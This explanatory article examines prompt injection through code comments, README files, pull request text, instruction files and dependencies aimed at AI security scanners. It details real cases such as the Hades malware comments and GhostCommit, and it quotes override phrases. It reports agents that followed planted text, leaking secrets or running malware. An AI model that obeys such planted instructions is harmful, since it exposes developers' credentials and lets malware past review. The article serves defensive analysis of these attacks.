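# Prompt injection through code comments and dependencies in AI code scanning

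## How can text inside code give instructions to an AI scanner?

An AI code scanner uses a language model to search source code for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker can exploit, or malware, which is code written to do harm. Programmers have long done this with static analysis, which checks code against fixed rules without running it. These rules mainly catch known bad patterns and cannot account for a change's purpose, and there is more code to check now that AI systems write much of it. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, where a project's code is stored, and includes a title, a description and the changed code.

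Much of what an AI scanner reads was written by people its operator doesn't know. Outsiders propose changes, and most projects include dependencies, which are third-party code usually fetched from a registry such as npm or PyPI. These contributors can include English text with their code, and a language model reads both. In indirect prompt injection, someone places text in material a model reads for its task, in order to change what the model does.

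### From files to findings

A scanner first selects what to read. *Introducing deepsec* describes an open-source scanner made by Vercel, which runs a hosting platform for web applications. deepsec begins with a simple pattern search over every file and passes on only the security-sensitive ones. A scanner of pull requests starts from the diff, the lines that a change adds or removes. Datadog's scanner, BewAIre, supplements the diff with facts about the author and the type of repository.

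The scanner's software then joins this material to the operator's instructions to form the prompt. OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* gives a complete example. In two short paragraphs, the operator identifies the two versions of the code to compare, asks the model to concentrate on matters such as authentication, file access and secrets, and requests a short review with affected lines, evidence and advice on fixes. The software may paste the code into the prompt, or the model may open the files while it works. Either way, the model reads one long text that contains both the operator's words and the contributors' words.

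That text can be no longer than the model's context window. The largest pull requests do not fit, and Datadog found that this limit made verdicts on large changes worse. BewAIre therefore splits a large diff into chunks, between files where it can, and has the model classify each one. It then applies the most severe verdict to the whole pull request, so if six chunks look benign and a seventh looks malicious, it reports the pull request as malicious.

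The model reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and writes its answer one token at a time. Ordinary software then turns the answer into an alert to an engineer, a comment on the pull request, or a pass or fail result in a CI pipeline, which is the set of automated jobs that build, test and scan code when someone proposes or merges a change. Many developers see only these alerts, comments and results, not the prompt.

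### Classifiers, reviewers and agents

The simplest scanner calls a model once for each piece of code. BewAIre began this way, giving the model a diff and its metadata and getting back a verdict of benign or malicious with a written reason. Misleading text could make the verdict or the reason wrong, but it could not make the model open a file or run a command because the model had no tools.

A pull request reviewer works more like a colleague who comments on proposed changes. These reviewers commonly read the title, description and earlier comments along with the diff, according to Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026). OpenAI's reviewer also considers relevant code elsewhere in the repository, according to *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*. In OpenAI's published sample workflow, the model can read the repository but not change it. A separate job posts the review and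 never receives the model's API key.

A scanning agent may run commands, open files or post comments as well as read code. OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan* describes five phases in which the agent models the threats to the project, looks for plausible weaknesses, tests or otherwise checks each one, works out whether an attacker could realistically reach it, and writes the report. deepsec sends agents to investigate each file that its pattern search picked out, then runs a second agent to weed out false findings. Testing a suspected weakness often means running something, so these tools need permission to do that. deepsec's documentation, in a copy on CodeKK, tells users to treat it like a coding agent with full shell access, which lets it run commands on the machine. The same passage also lists prompt injection from dependencies as a possible concern.

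Products mix these designs. OpenAI's sample reviewer is itself an agent with few permissions, and Datadog has since combined a classifier with an agent that runs after it. In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe a cheap model that screens every change and a stronger one, with tools, that investigates whatever the first flags. On 690 test diffs, adding the agent raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to none. The agent never examines changes that the filter has cleared, so Datadog tuned the filter to flag more of them. The company now runs the same pair over whole dependency packages, where the agent gets an outline of the files and chooses which parts to open.

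### Why a compiler ignores a comment and a model does not

The Python function below looks up a user in a database. It is an invented example, and nobody has reviewed it.

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    # Reviewed by the security team: name is checked upstream.
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    cursor = db.cursor()
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchone()
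```

The third line is unsafe because it inserts whatever the visitor typed directly into a command in SQL, the language of database queries. A visitor who types a quotation mark and some SQL can change what the command does. This flaw, called SQL injection, is one of the oldest in web software.

The second line is a comment, so it has no effect on the running program. Python discards comments before it translates the code into instructions for the machine, and compilers for other languages do the same.

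A language model receives the file as text. The comment is in the same sequence of tokens as the query below it and the operator's instructions above it, and every one of those tokens can influence the answer. This usually helps, because honest comments explain what the code is meant to do, and a reviewer often needs to know that to notice that the code does something else.

The unsafe query illustrates the deeper problem, because it too confuses data with instructions. Databases have a dependable fix, the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a slot in it, and the database treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value, never as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no such slot. There is "only ever 'next token'", meaning that the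 model predicts how the text so far will continue, and nothing in that process fixes some tokens as instructions and others as data.

Developers can mark the untrusted part of a prompt or train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions, and both make a successful injection less likely. But both impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one built in, so David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is. This argument, based on how models work, is a reason to doubt any guarantee against injection, but only tests can show how often a given model will follow a given injected instruction.

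Some scanners are designed to follow certain text in the repository, which makes it harder to separate instructions from the text being scanned. OpenAI explains that a Codex Security scan can take guidance from an AGENTS.md file, in which a project sets out its trust boundaries and declares areas out of scope. A rule that nothing in a repository counts as an instruction would disable that feature.

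### Where the idea came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, people mostly pictured an attacker typing the misleading prompt directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker never touches the system but leaves text where the system will later retrieve it. They used text hidden in a web page to attack Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, and also demonstrated indirect injection on applications they had built around GPT-4.

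Their experiments already included code. They put an injection in a comment inside a software package and tested whether it would affect GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed, once the programmer had opened that package in the editor. The comment could affect Copilot's suggestions, but the effect was "very sensitive to context" and dropped significantly when the text was inside a larger application. The test is poor evidence of how a security scanner behaves today, because Copilot was completing code and used a model that is now several generations old.

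### An order and a false claim

The comment in `find_user` is deceptive because it makes a false statement about the code, but it contains no instruction. If it also said "do not flag this", it would contain an embedded instruction. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested both kinds. One set of comments only misdescribed the code, for instance by calling a query parameterised when it was not. Another set combined invented security reviews and ticket numbers with a request not to report the flaw. Thornton treats all of these as indirect prompt injection, since the attacker controls only material that the model reads. That is a fair use of the term, but it covers two different failures, accepting a false statement about the code and following an instruction embedded in it.

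An instruction embedded in code works when the model mistakes a contributor's text for part of its task and in effect follows the contributor instead of the operator. A deceptive comment can work while the model is still doing what the operator asked. The model looks for vulnerabilities and weighs the evidence, but gives a false statement too much weight. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop the embedded instruction but not the deceptive comment, because a claim about code is data that the model is supposed to read.

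Orders and false claims need different defences. Against orders, developers can train models to disregard instructions in the material, search for text addressed to the scanner, and limit what an agent can do. The defence against a false claim is to check it. In `find_user`, a scanner can detect that the query is unsafe and that the function has no protection of its own. Finding out whether another part of the program really checks `name` first requires reading other files, which an agent can do but a classifier that receives only this function cannot.

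A comment's wording is also a weak guide to whether it is malicious. Honest programmers rarely write orders to a security scanner, but they often write "checked upstream", and it is often true, so a filter that removed every such remark would also remove a lot of good information. Thornton's threat model requires comments plausible enough to pass a basic human review, because a human reviewer would probably notice a crude command to ignore all instructions.

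A false claim can influence a scanner's verdict, but an attacker will usually need an instruction to make an agent hand over a password, because the agent's task doesn't call for it.

### What can go wrong

The rest of the subject concerns three harms, which correspond to threats that Greshake and colleagues listed in 2023 under manipulated content, availability and information gathering.

The most obvious is a missed finding. The scan finishes, the report looks normal, and the vulnerability or the malware is not in it.

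A scan can also end with no verdict. The model may refuse the task, run out of room or time, or return an answer that the software cannot use. If the pipeline treats a missing verdict as approval, the code gets through. Some products guard against this. The command-line version of Codex Security returns one exit code when a completed scan contains a finding above the chosen severity and another when the scan was incomplete or failed. According to the package's documentation, copied on Socket's *@openai/codex-security*, this keeps an incomplete or failed scan from being mistaken for a pass. deepsec runs a classifier after each research step to check whether the model refused. Vercel has found refusals to be "a non-issue" with the two models it recommends, Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5. That finding comes from general use of its own prompt, and Vercel does not report a test on code written to provoke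 a refusal.

The third harm is a leaked secret, which is mostly a risk with agents. Programs often get passwords, keys and tokens from environment variables, which are named values that a running program can read. A scanner in a CI pipeline typically gets its model key this way, and other credentials may be there too. Local Codex Security scans run with the user's permissions and do not pause for approval, so OpenAI advises users to remove unrelated credentials before scanning. In 2026 Microsoft reported a flaw that could have let text on GitHub lead Anthropic's Claude Code action to expose such secrets, and Anthropic has fixed it.

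### Counting misses

Researchers usually measure the first harm with the detection rate, the share of truly vulnerable or malicious samples that a scanner flags. Doutre and colleagues report a rate of 95.5% for BewAIre on confirmed malicious packages. A scanner that flagged everything would score 100%, so researchers also need to measure false alarms. Vercel puts deepsec's false positive rate at roughly 10–20%.

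To measure the effect of misleading text, a researcher runs the scanner on the same code samples with and without the text. An induced miss is a problem that the scanner finds in the plain code but misses when the text is added. Suppose a scanner flags 90 of 100 vulnerable functions. With deceptive comments added, it misses five of those 90 but flags three that it had missed before, for a total of 88. The detection rate falls by two percentage points, but there are five induced misses. In general, if the scanner newly misses *b* and newly flags *c* of *n* vulnerable samples, the detection rate falls by (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

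A scanner's overall detection rate can stay the same even when the samples it detects change. When Thornton ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99 samples, the detection rate was 91.9% both without comments and with adversarial ones. But with adversarial comments, the model missed four samples it had detected without them and detected four others it had missed without them. Thornton ran each version of each sample only once, and a model's answers can vary a little between runs. Four new misses offset by four new detections is about what chance alone would produce, so a miss that appears only with the comment in a single pair of runs does not prove that the comment caused it.

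## Where in a project can such text sit, and who can put it there?

Misleading text can sit in almost any part of a project that contains words. A pull request scanner usually reads a proposed change before a maintainer has accepted it, so an outsider needs no special permission to add text that the model will read. The places differ in how likely a person is to notice the text, and in whether the scanner is meant to treat it as evidence about the code or as instructions.

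| Place | Who can write there | Does a human reviewer normally see it? | What the scanner is meant to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and docstrings | Anyone who proposes a change; authors of dependencies | Yes in a pull request, rarely in a dependency | Use it as evidence |
| String values | The same people | Yes, but long or encoded strings are hard to read | Use it as evidence |
| Identifiers | The same people | Yes, as part of the code | Use it as evidence |
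| READMEs and package metadata | Maintainers and publishers; outsiders can propose changes | They see the displayed page, without its hidden parts | Use it as evidence; an agent may also follow setup steps |
| Pull request titles and descriptions | Anyone who can open a pull request | They see the title, but not hidden parts of the description | Use it as evidence of the change's purpose |
| Instruction files for agents | Maintainers; outsiders can propose changes | Yes, though it can pass for routine configuration | Follow it |
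| Images | Anyone who proposes a change | Often not | Usually nothing, unless the tool opens images |

The last column describes the design. A model may still follow an order that it finds in a comment.

### Comments, strings and names

A docstring is a description that a Python programmer writes at the top of a function or file. Unlike a comment, it normally stays available while the program runs, and documentation tools often publish it. Reviewers see comments and docstrings in the diff but may not verify them. For example, a reviewer who reads in `find_user` that `name` is checked upstream may believe it.

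String values are text that the program uses, such as error messages, web page templates and database queries. A scanner can't skip them, because they may contain the flaw, as in `find_user`. Many programs now store prompts for language models as strings, so a sentence addressed to a model may be an ordinary part of the product.

Identifiers are the names programmers give to variables, functions and files. Renaming `name` to `safe_name` in `find_user` would not change how the function runs, but it would falsely imply that the value is safe. A filter that removes comments would leave the misleading name in place.

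### READMEs and package metadata

A README is a project's introductory page. The project's maintainers write it, and its readers are mostly other people's agents, for example when a developer asks a coding assistant to add the project's library to a program. Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that an attack in a README therefore usually requires maintainers willing to attack their own users. They searched the READMEs of GitHub's two million most-starred repositories for text that people can't see but an AI system can read.

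They found text directed at AI in 107 repositories and counted it as an attack in only four. These four were two repositories and a renamed copy of each, so there were only two different attacks. One told language models to buy a project's tokens, and the other told coding agents to run a long download and training job without asking the user to confirm. A further search of 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories found no attacks.

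In 105 of the 107 repositories, the text was in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't show to people visiting the project's page. A reviewer can see the comment when a pull request adds it to a README, because GitHub normally shows the raw text of changed lines. Only one repository used invisible Unicode characters, which feature in many demonstrations of prompt injection.

Package metadata includes the name, description and links that a registry displays. The publisher writes it, and it may not match the source repository. The same README may also look different on a registry than on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo note that GitHub removes styling that can make text invisible, while package registries apply it.

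### Pull requests and issues

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open a pull request or an issue (a bug report or feature request), and the maintainers' own agents read it. Researchers have used even the titles, which are fully visible, to steal credentials. Descriptions can contain HTML comments, which a maintainer doesn't see on the rendered page but the maintainer's agent may read.

Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. They confirmed 43 hidden attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Thirty-nine were in issues and four in pull requests. Seventeen targeted an agent that sorts new issues, five an agent in a CI pipeline and two a code reviewer. The rest addressed any agent that read them.

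These figures suggest that hidden attacks on code reviewers are rare in this part of GitHub. They don't show how often attackers put text aimed at scanners in source code, because the count excludes code, commit messages, instruction files and all visible text.

The hidden note in one of the attacks, on Microsoft's agent-framework project, combined a false claim that the issue had already been reviewed with an order for the agent that screens new issues to let it through. To see whether such attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models with simulated tools. The smallest model, gpt-5.6-luna, carried out all or part of the injected action in eight cases, and the other four never did. They ran each attack only once per model, with prompts that only approximated those of the real projects.

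A filter that flags new accounts would have caught few of these attackers. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old when the attack was posted. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed, where agents can still read the text.

Hidden text is usually harmless, and some projects depend on it. GitHub copies a project's template into new pull requests, so a hidden note under a contributor's name may have been written by the maintainers. Nakibly and Babo checked 13,141 items that their classifiers had flagged and found that 60% contained only template text. Two thirds of the 2,281 findings they confirmed came from projects that coordinate their own agents through hidden comments.

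Forty-seven of those comments, in ten projects, recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could type the same words. An agent that accepts them without checking who wrote them would treat an outsider's text as a maintainer's decision. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the agents check authorship, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real markers.

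A visible false statement can mislead an agent even when the agent could check the statement against the code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes authorised attacks on an assistant that diagnosed reported issues and could browse the project's files. When an issue contained an error trace that did not match the code, the assistant often accepted the issue as accurate.

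On July 21, 2026, the security company Manifold Security published a proof of concept in which an attacker hid text in a pull request's description. It involved Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting and building software, and the server Microsoft supplies to let AI agents use that service through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. *Microsoft Built the Guardrail. It Just Forgot One Door* (2026) describes how a developer asked an agent to review the pull request and the agent then exfiltrated data.

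*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes an attack that required only the ability to write a pull request description. The agent used the developer's permissions, so it could reach sensitive data that the attacker could not. Human review offered no protection because the browser did not display the injected text. Microsoft had a safeguard, but it did not cover this route.

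Bug reports and work items on the same service carry a similar risk. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance on a British environment department site, warns that an attacker could hide a command in them. It also explains that administrators can limit the agent to certain areas, such as repositories or wikis. That would reduce what a misled agent could reach, but text in the areas it can still read could mislead it.

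### Instruction files and images

Like Codex Security, many coding agents take guidance from files such as AGENTS.md, which they look for before starting work. Maintainers use these files to explain how to build the project and which conventions to follow. The tool already presents such a file as guidance, so an attacker who can change it does not have to make the model mistake data for an instruction.

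It therefore matters which copy of the file the scanner reads. If it reads the copy in the main branch, which contains the code that maintainers have accepted, an outsider has to get a change approved before the scanner reads it. If it reads the copy in the pull request, an outsider can write instructions for the review of their own code.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes GhostCommit, a proof of concept by the academic ASSET Research Group. A pull request adds an innocent-looking PNG image that contains the malicious instructions, along with an AGENTS.md instruction file that refers to the image. A human reviewer may read the file and never open the image, and a scanner that processes only text won't detect the instructions in the image either.

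The attack happens after the project has accepted the change. A developer gives a coding agent an unrelated task, and the agent reads the image because the project's conventions point to it. The agent then collects secrets from sensitive files and writes them into the source code in disguised form. Anyone who can read the code and knows what to look for can recover them.

The researchers found that the tool around the model mattered more than the model. In Cursor and Antigravity, two AI coding tools, Claude Sonnet followed the image's instructions and wrote the secrets into the code. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model read the same convention and refused, as did every other model the researchers tried there. Testing a model on its own is therefore weak evidence about a product built on it, because the product determines which files to load and which to present as trustworthy.

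### What dependencies add

Developers can usually see who proposes a change to their project's code. They seldom know who wrote their dependencies, and most dependencies bring in others. Developers also read very little dependency code. When a pull request updates a package, the reviewer may see only a new version number and checksum, even if the update replaces thousands of lines.

A comment in a dependency can reach a scanner before anyone on the project has seen it, so an attacker has less need to make it sound plausible to a human reviewer. Attackers have already put blunt instructions to AI scanners in published packages.

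An update can also change the text after a project has approved the package. Developers can prevent this by pinning the dependency, which means recording the exact version to install, usually with a checksum. Without a pin, the next build may fetch a changed package. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, an account of a long series of attacks on software packages, describes how attackers tampered with Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, in March 2026. CI pipelines that installed Trivy without pinning a version downloaded and ran the attackers' program.

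A package from a trusted publisher can also be malicious. In May 2026 attackers broke into the build system of TanStack, an open-source project, and published 84 malicious files across 42 of its packages within six minutes. Because the attackers used TanStack's own system, the files had valid provenance, which is a signed record of where and how software was built. That record was accurate, but it could not show that the packages' contents were safe or their comments true.

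Pinning can also fail if the software that should enforce it has a flaw. *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, describes an attack in which someone replaces a trusted plugin for a coding agent with a malicious one. The agent then installs the replacement automatically, despite the pin. The flaw affected Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini. AIR says plugin marketplaces cannot fix it, so users have to update the agents.

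### Text that a model reads and code that a machine runs

Misleading text has no effect until a model reads it, and the model may still ignore it. Malicious code does not depend on a model's judgement and can run when someone installs a package, as in the Shai-Hulud attacks of September and November 2025. It can also run later, as when attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, and their code ran every time Python started on an affected machine.

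A classifier can read an installation script without running it, but a scanning agent that installs the package to test it runs the script, as a user would. An attacker can include in one package both text meant to get it past the scanner and code that does damage once someone installs it.

On June 5, 2026, attackers used a contributor's compromised account to plant both kinds of file in a Microsoft repository, Azure/durabletask. They added four configuration files, each for a different coding tool. According to Zscaler, the files for Claude Code, Visual Studio Code and Gemini contained settings that could run a command when a developer opened the project or started a session. The file for Cursor was a prompt injection, a rule that Cursor would give its model every time, so it would work only if the model followed it.

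Developers could trigger the attack just by downloading the repository and opening it in one of these tools, without installing anything. Scanners that check packages in registries do not examine such files, and reviewers tend to treat them as settings, so Zscaler recommends reviewing them as carefully as source code. GitHub responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories across four organisations.

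Similar problems have turned up in the configuration of Git, which tracks changes to code. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that could let a repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched when the article appeared in September. Training a model to ignore malicious instructions would not necessarily help, because Git can run a command from its configuration without the model reading it.

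Harmless-looking text can also lead an agent to run malicious code. On June 25, 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN security team demonstrated this with Claude Code and a repository that anyone could have published. According to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*, the repository contained only setup notes and what looked like normal installation steps, with no malicious code or instructions. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) explains that following those steps led the agent to fetch and run a malicious program from elsewhere on the internet.

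The program opened a remote connection that gave the attacker control of the developer's account, including its code and keys. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* describes three levels of indirection, each of which looked innocent. 0DIN tested a coding agent that was setting up a project, but a scanning agent may also need to set up a project before it can test a suspected flaw. Reading the repository beforehand would not have revealed the malicious program, because it arrived only during setup.

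## What have attackers put in real packages, and did it work?

Attackers have put text meant for AI scanners into packages on npm and PyPI. The two best-documented attacks also used ordinary malware, which ran on victims' machines whether or not a model read the text, so the text could only help hide the malware. A later test found that some models will not answer when given a file containing such text, but the companies that analysed the two attacks do not name any scanner in everyday use that let a package through because of it.

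### An npm package that stole environment variables

In February 2024, the user hamburgerisland uploaded the package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 to npm. Its name imitates eslint-plugin-unicorn, a popular add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. The package only stole data. Koi, a security company, found that the uploader had copied the real package's README but included no checking rules or plugin settings.

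The package stole data without using a language model. A developer only had to install it, because npm lets a package include a postinstall hook, a script that runs automatically after installation. This package's hook collected all the environment variables available to it and sent them to an address at Pipedream, a legitimate automation service, so the traffic looked like that of ordinary developer tools.

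In version 1.2.1, the attacker stored a short message to AI scanners as a string in a variable named `prompt`, which the code never uses. The message starts with an instruction, "please, forget everything you know", and then falsely claims that the code is legitimate and has passed tests in an internal sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs. A filter that removes comments would leave the message in place because it is a string.

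The message is probably not why the package stayed on npm for almost two years. On February 20, 2024, OpenSSF Package Analysis, a public project that looks for malicious packages, identified version 1.1.6 as malicious, and vulnerability databases recorded the finding. npm did not remove the package. The attacker then published new versions that behaved the same way, and the databases did not flag them because their entries covered only version 1.1.6. Koi blames the version-specific entries and npm's failure to act on the finding.

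When The Hacker News (2025) covered the case in December, the package was still available and had 18,988 downloads. Mirrors and security scanners also download packages, so this count is not the number of victims.

Koi does not know whether the message fooled any tool. It also does not report when the attacker added the message, which may be much newer than the package. Koi's engine looks for code that tries to manipulate AI tools, and the message triggered its alert. Without the message, the engine might have been less likely to flag version 1.2.1.

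### The Hades packages on PyPI

The next attack, part of the Shai-Hulud series, was much larger. The series is named after a worm, a self-copying program that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. Zscaler links the early waves to a group called TeamPCP with high confidence, but is less sure about anything after May 12, 2026. That day, the group published the worm's complete source code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and reportedly offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built from it. Similar code is therefore no longer good evidence that the same people are behind an attack.

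In Zscaler's comparison of the waves, text aimed at AI scanners first appears in June 2026, after the release. Most sources call the June wave Hades, after a phrase in the descriptions of the GitHub repositories where the malware stored stolen data. Zscaler also uses the name for the TanStack attack in May, which contained no text aimed at AI scanners.

Accounts of the June wave give different dates and totals, mainly because it came in at least two batches. Socket, a company that checks dependencies for malicious code, first reported 37 malicious wheels (ready-to-install Python package files) from 19 packages. The Hacker News (2026) listed all 19. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* then added 23 package versions.

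Socket's second report calls the first its weekend report, so the first batch probably dates from June 6–7 or earlier. Zscaler dates the first batch to Monday, June 8, but that date fits the second batch better. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that attackers uploaded malicious versions of six bioinformatics packages on June 8, and Socket lists six such packages among its 23 additions.

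Across the two batches, Socket counted 60 malicious files and versions from 37 PyPI packages. The first batch also had 37 wheels, so the number 37 in coverage of the attack can refer to either count. Socket's count for the wider campaign, including npm, was 471 at the time, though SC Media gave it as 473.

For the first batch, the attackers used a maintainer's compromised account, so they could put anything in new versions of packages that people already trusted. Several packages in the second batch were also real research tools, such as ensmallen, a library for machine learning on graphs. Others were imitations that anyone could have published. One was called rsquests, after the popular requests library, and several had names that would appeal to developers connecting AI models to other software.

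Wheels in the first batch contained a .pth file, which Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run before anyone used the package. In the bioinformatics packages, Socket found the trigger in compiled code, where someone reviewing only the Python source would not see it. In both cases, the malware downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run a file named _index.js, which looked for passwords, keys and tokens for GitHub, package registries, cloud services and AI tools. Socket notes that the loader in the first batch was unreliable and may not always have found _index.js, so some installations may not have led to a theft.

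The attackers put the text for AI scanners in a long comment at the top of _index.js. Bun skips the comment and runs the obfuscated program underneath.

A missed package could lead to deleted files as well as stolen passwords. StepSecurity, which sells protection for CI pipelines, found that the malware installed a background service that kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the developer revoked the token, the service deleted the developer's files. When cleaning up an infected machine, it is therefore safer to stop the service before revoking the token.

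### Was the Hades text meant to get approval or a refusal?

StepSecurity interprets the comment as an order to ignore the code below it, classify the package as clean and write a favourable report. A scanner that followed this order would give a wrong verdict. Socket describes a mix of fake system instructions and material that AI companies' policies forbid, and concludes that the attackers wanted to provoke a refusal, which would leave the scanner with no verdict.

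StepSecurity and Socket almost certainly examined the same attack. StepSecurity lists eight affected package versions and reports that they carried an identical payload. All of them except nhmpy 2.4.7 are also in Socket's second batch. Both companies found the text at the top of _index.js.

They may not have examined the same files, though. StepSecurity found the trigger for these packages in ordinary Python code, while Socket found it in compiled code. Zscaler also lists two variants of _index.js with different digital fingerprints. The comment itself could also differ, but neither company reports a difference.

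Other reporting on the comment supports Socket. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, the comment tells the model that it has no safety rules and then asks for biological and nuclear weapons. This request makes a refusal more likely, so it would not help an attacker who only wanted a clean verdict. In a single informal test, a user on X gave the file to Anthropic's Fable and received a "Chat paused" message, which was a refusal rather than a favourable report.

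StepSecurity may still be right about part of the comment, because the fake system instructions could include an order to approve the package. Zscaler describes a false clean verdict as the observed aim and refusal as another way a scanner could fail, but it relies on StepSecurity for this. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) supports the view that the comment was meant to trigger a refusal, but it takes its details from Socket, so it isn't independent evidence either.

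JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing and securing software packages, also found text meant to provoke a refusal, but in a different file. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes an npm package from the same campaign whose malicious file, index.js, ran from a preinstall hook, which npm executes before installing a package. The text at the top of the file resembled classified documents about weapons and contained no request for a clean verdict. This shows that someone in the campaign was trying to provoke refusals and that such text had also reached npm, but it can't establish what the attackers wanted from the comment in the PyPI packages.

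### JFrog's refusal test

Cohen tested how several models reacted to the npm file when used in the ways people normally use them: in chatbots, through an API (the interface other software uses to call a model), in the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local machine.

Claude refused in every setup, including Claude Code. Gemini refused when called through its API, but its chatbot read the file and identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen also read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the obfuscated program.

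Cohen attributes the refusals to guardrails, safety systems separate from the model that check its input and output. When a guardrail detects forbidden material, it stops the answer and replaces it with a refusal. In the blocked cases, Cohen could see part of the answer before it disappeared. The model had already pointed out the suspicious program, the obfuscation and the planted text. The planted text had not misled the model about the package, but the user never received the model's analysis.

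The two Gemini results are good evidence for this explanation, since the same model analyzed the file through one interface and refused through the other. Reading the file in a different order would not prevent a refusal. According to Cohen, a guardrail evaluates the whole input at once, so it would react to the text wherever it appeared.

The test does not show how much of the effect came from the planted text, because Cohen does not report running the same file with the text removed. Guardrails also look for malware, so the obfuscated program alone might have caused some of the refusals. Nor does the test prove that the text caused any misses. Cohen used only one file and does not report how many times each setup received it.

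A scanner built for malware might do better than a general chatbot. Tom's Hardware expects companies to configure models more suitably for such work, which seems reasonable. But Claude Code and the Gemini API both refused, and they are closer than a chatbot to what a company would build on.

These results date from June 2026. Cohen expected them to change as vendors adjusted their guardrails, so they are not a reliable guide to which models are safe now. An operator can learn that only by testing the current model through the interface the scanner uses.

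### Why no verdict should not count as a pass

A refusal leads to a miss if the pipeline blocks only packages that the model labels "malicious", because a package with no label goes through. A pipeline that admits only packages labeled "benign" would keep the same package out.

Both Cohen and Zscaler recommend treating a missing verdict as a reason to investigate further. Cohen suggests passing the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. Zscaler says a refusal should always lead to escalation and never clear the file. The same rule makes sense for a scan that runs out of time or returns an answer the software can't read. Operators can apply the rule using Codex Security's separate exit code for incomplete scans and deepsec's check for refusals.

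This will cause some extra work, because a harmless package may also set off a guardrail, for instance if it contains example attacks for testing security software. Sending every refusal straight to a person could be expensive at a company that scans thousands of changes a week, so it helps to run an automated check first.

The rule does not help if the text causes a model to label a malicious package benign, because the pipeline then receives a normal answer and does not escalate. The disagreement over the Hades comment therefore affects which defense an operator needed. If Socket is right, changing how the pipeline handles refusals could have stopped the attack, whereas on StepSecurity's account the operator would have needed a second check on packages that the model had approved.

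That second check doesn't need a language model. The npm package in JFrog's test supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and have nothing to run, yet it had a preinstall hook, decoded and ran a large block of obfuscated code, and used Bun for no obvious reason. A simple rule can detect each of these signs, and comments in the code won't change the result. Socket makes the same point about the Hades files, which remained visible to pattern matching and to tools that analyse what a program does.

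Endor Labs also found that the attackers had uploaded the six bioinformatics packages to PyPI with Bun, another warning sign because Python developers normally use Python's own publishing tools. Endor Labs quarantined all six within 30 minutes of publication.

Even a tool with no security purpose can stop an attack. The Hacker News reports that someone took over a GitHub account linked to gpt-pilot, an open-source AI tool for developers, and added a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm. The attacker tried twice to get the code through the project's CI pipeline, but failed both times because ruff, a program that checks the formatting of Python code, found that the new file broke the project's style rules. The project was lucky, since an attacker can easily format a file correctly, but the check worked because it did not depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

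Cohen also advises treating an attempt to manipulate the scanner as a warning in itself, as Koi's engine did with the npm string. Nakibly and Babo found that most hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub is harmless, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for instructions telling a malware scanner what verdict to give. Still, the package might be a test file published by a security company, so a person should review it before anyone reports its author as an attacker.

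### A package that floods the scanner with text

By mid-June 2026, Socket had reported another npm package in *npm Package Uses Prompt Injection and Token Flooding to Disrupt AI Malware Scanners*. According to Socket's summary, the package "tests AI malware scanners" with prompt injection, comments that trigger safety systems, obfuscated JavaScript and context flooding, which means supplying enough text to fill the model's context window.

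A scanner that receives more text than the model can read must split it, drop some of it or give up. If it splits the text and keeps the most severe verdict, as BewAIre does, the added text mostly makes the scan slower and more expensive. If it gives up, it returns no verdict, and a pipeline that escalates missing verdicts will catch the package.

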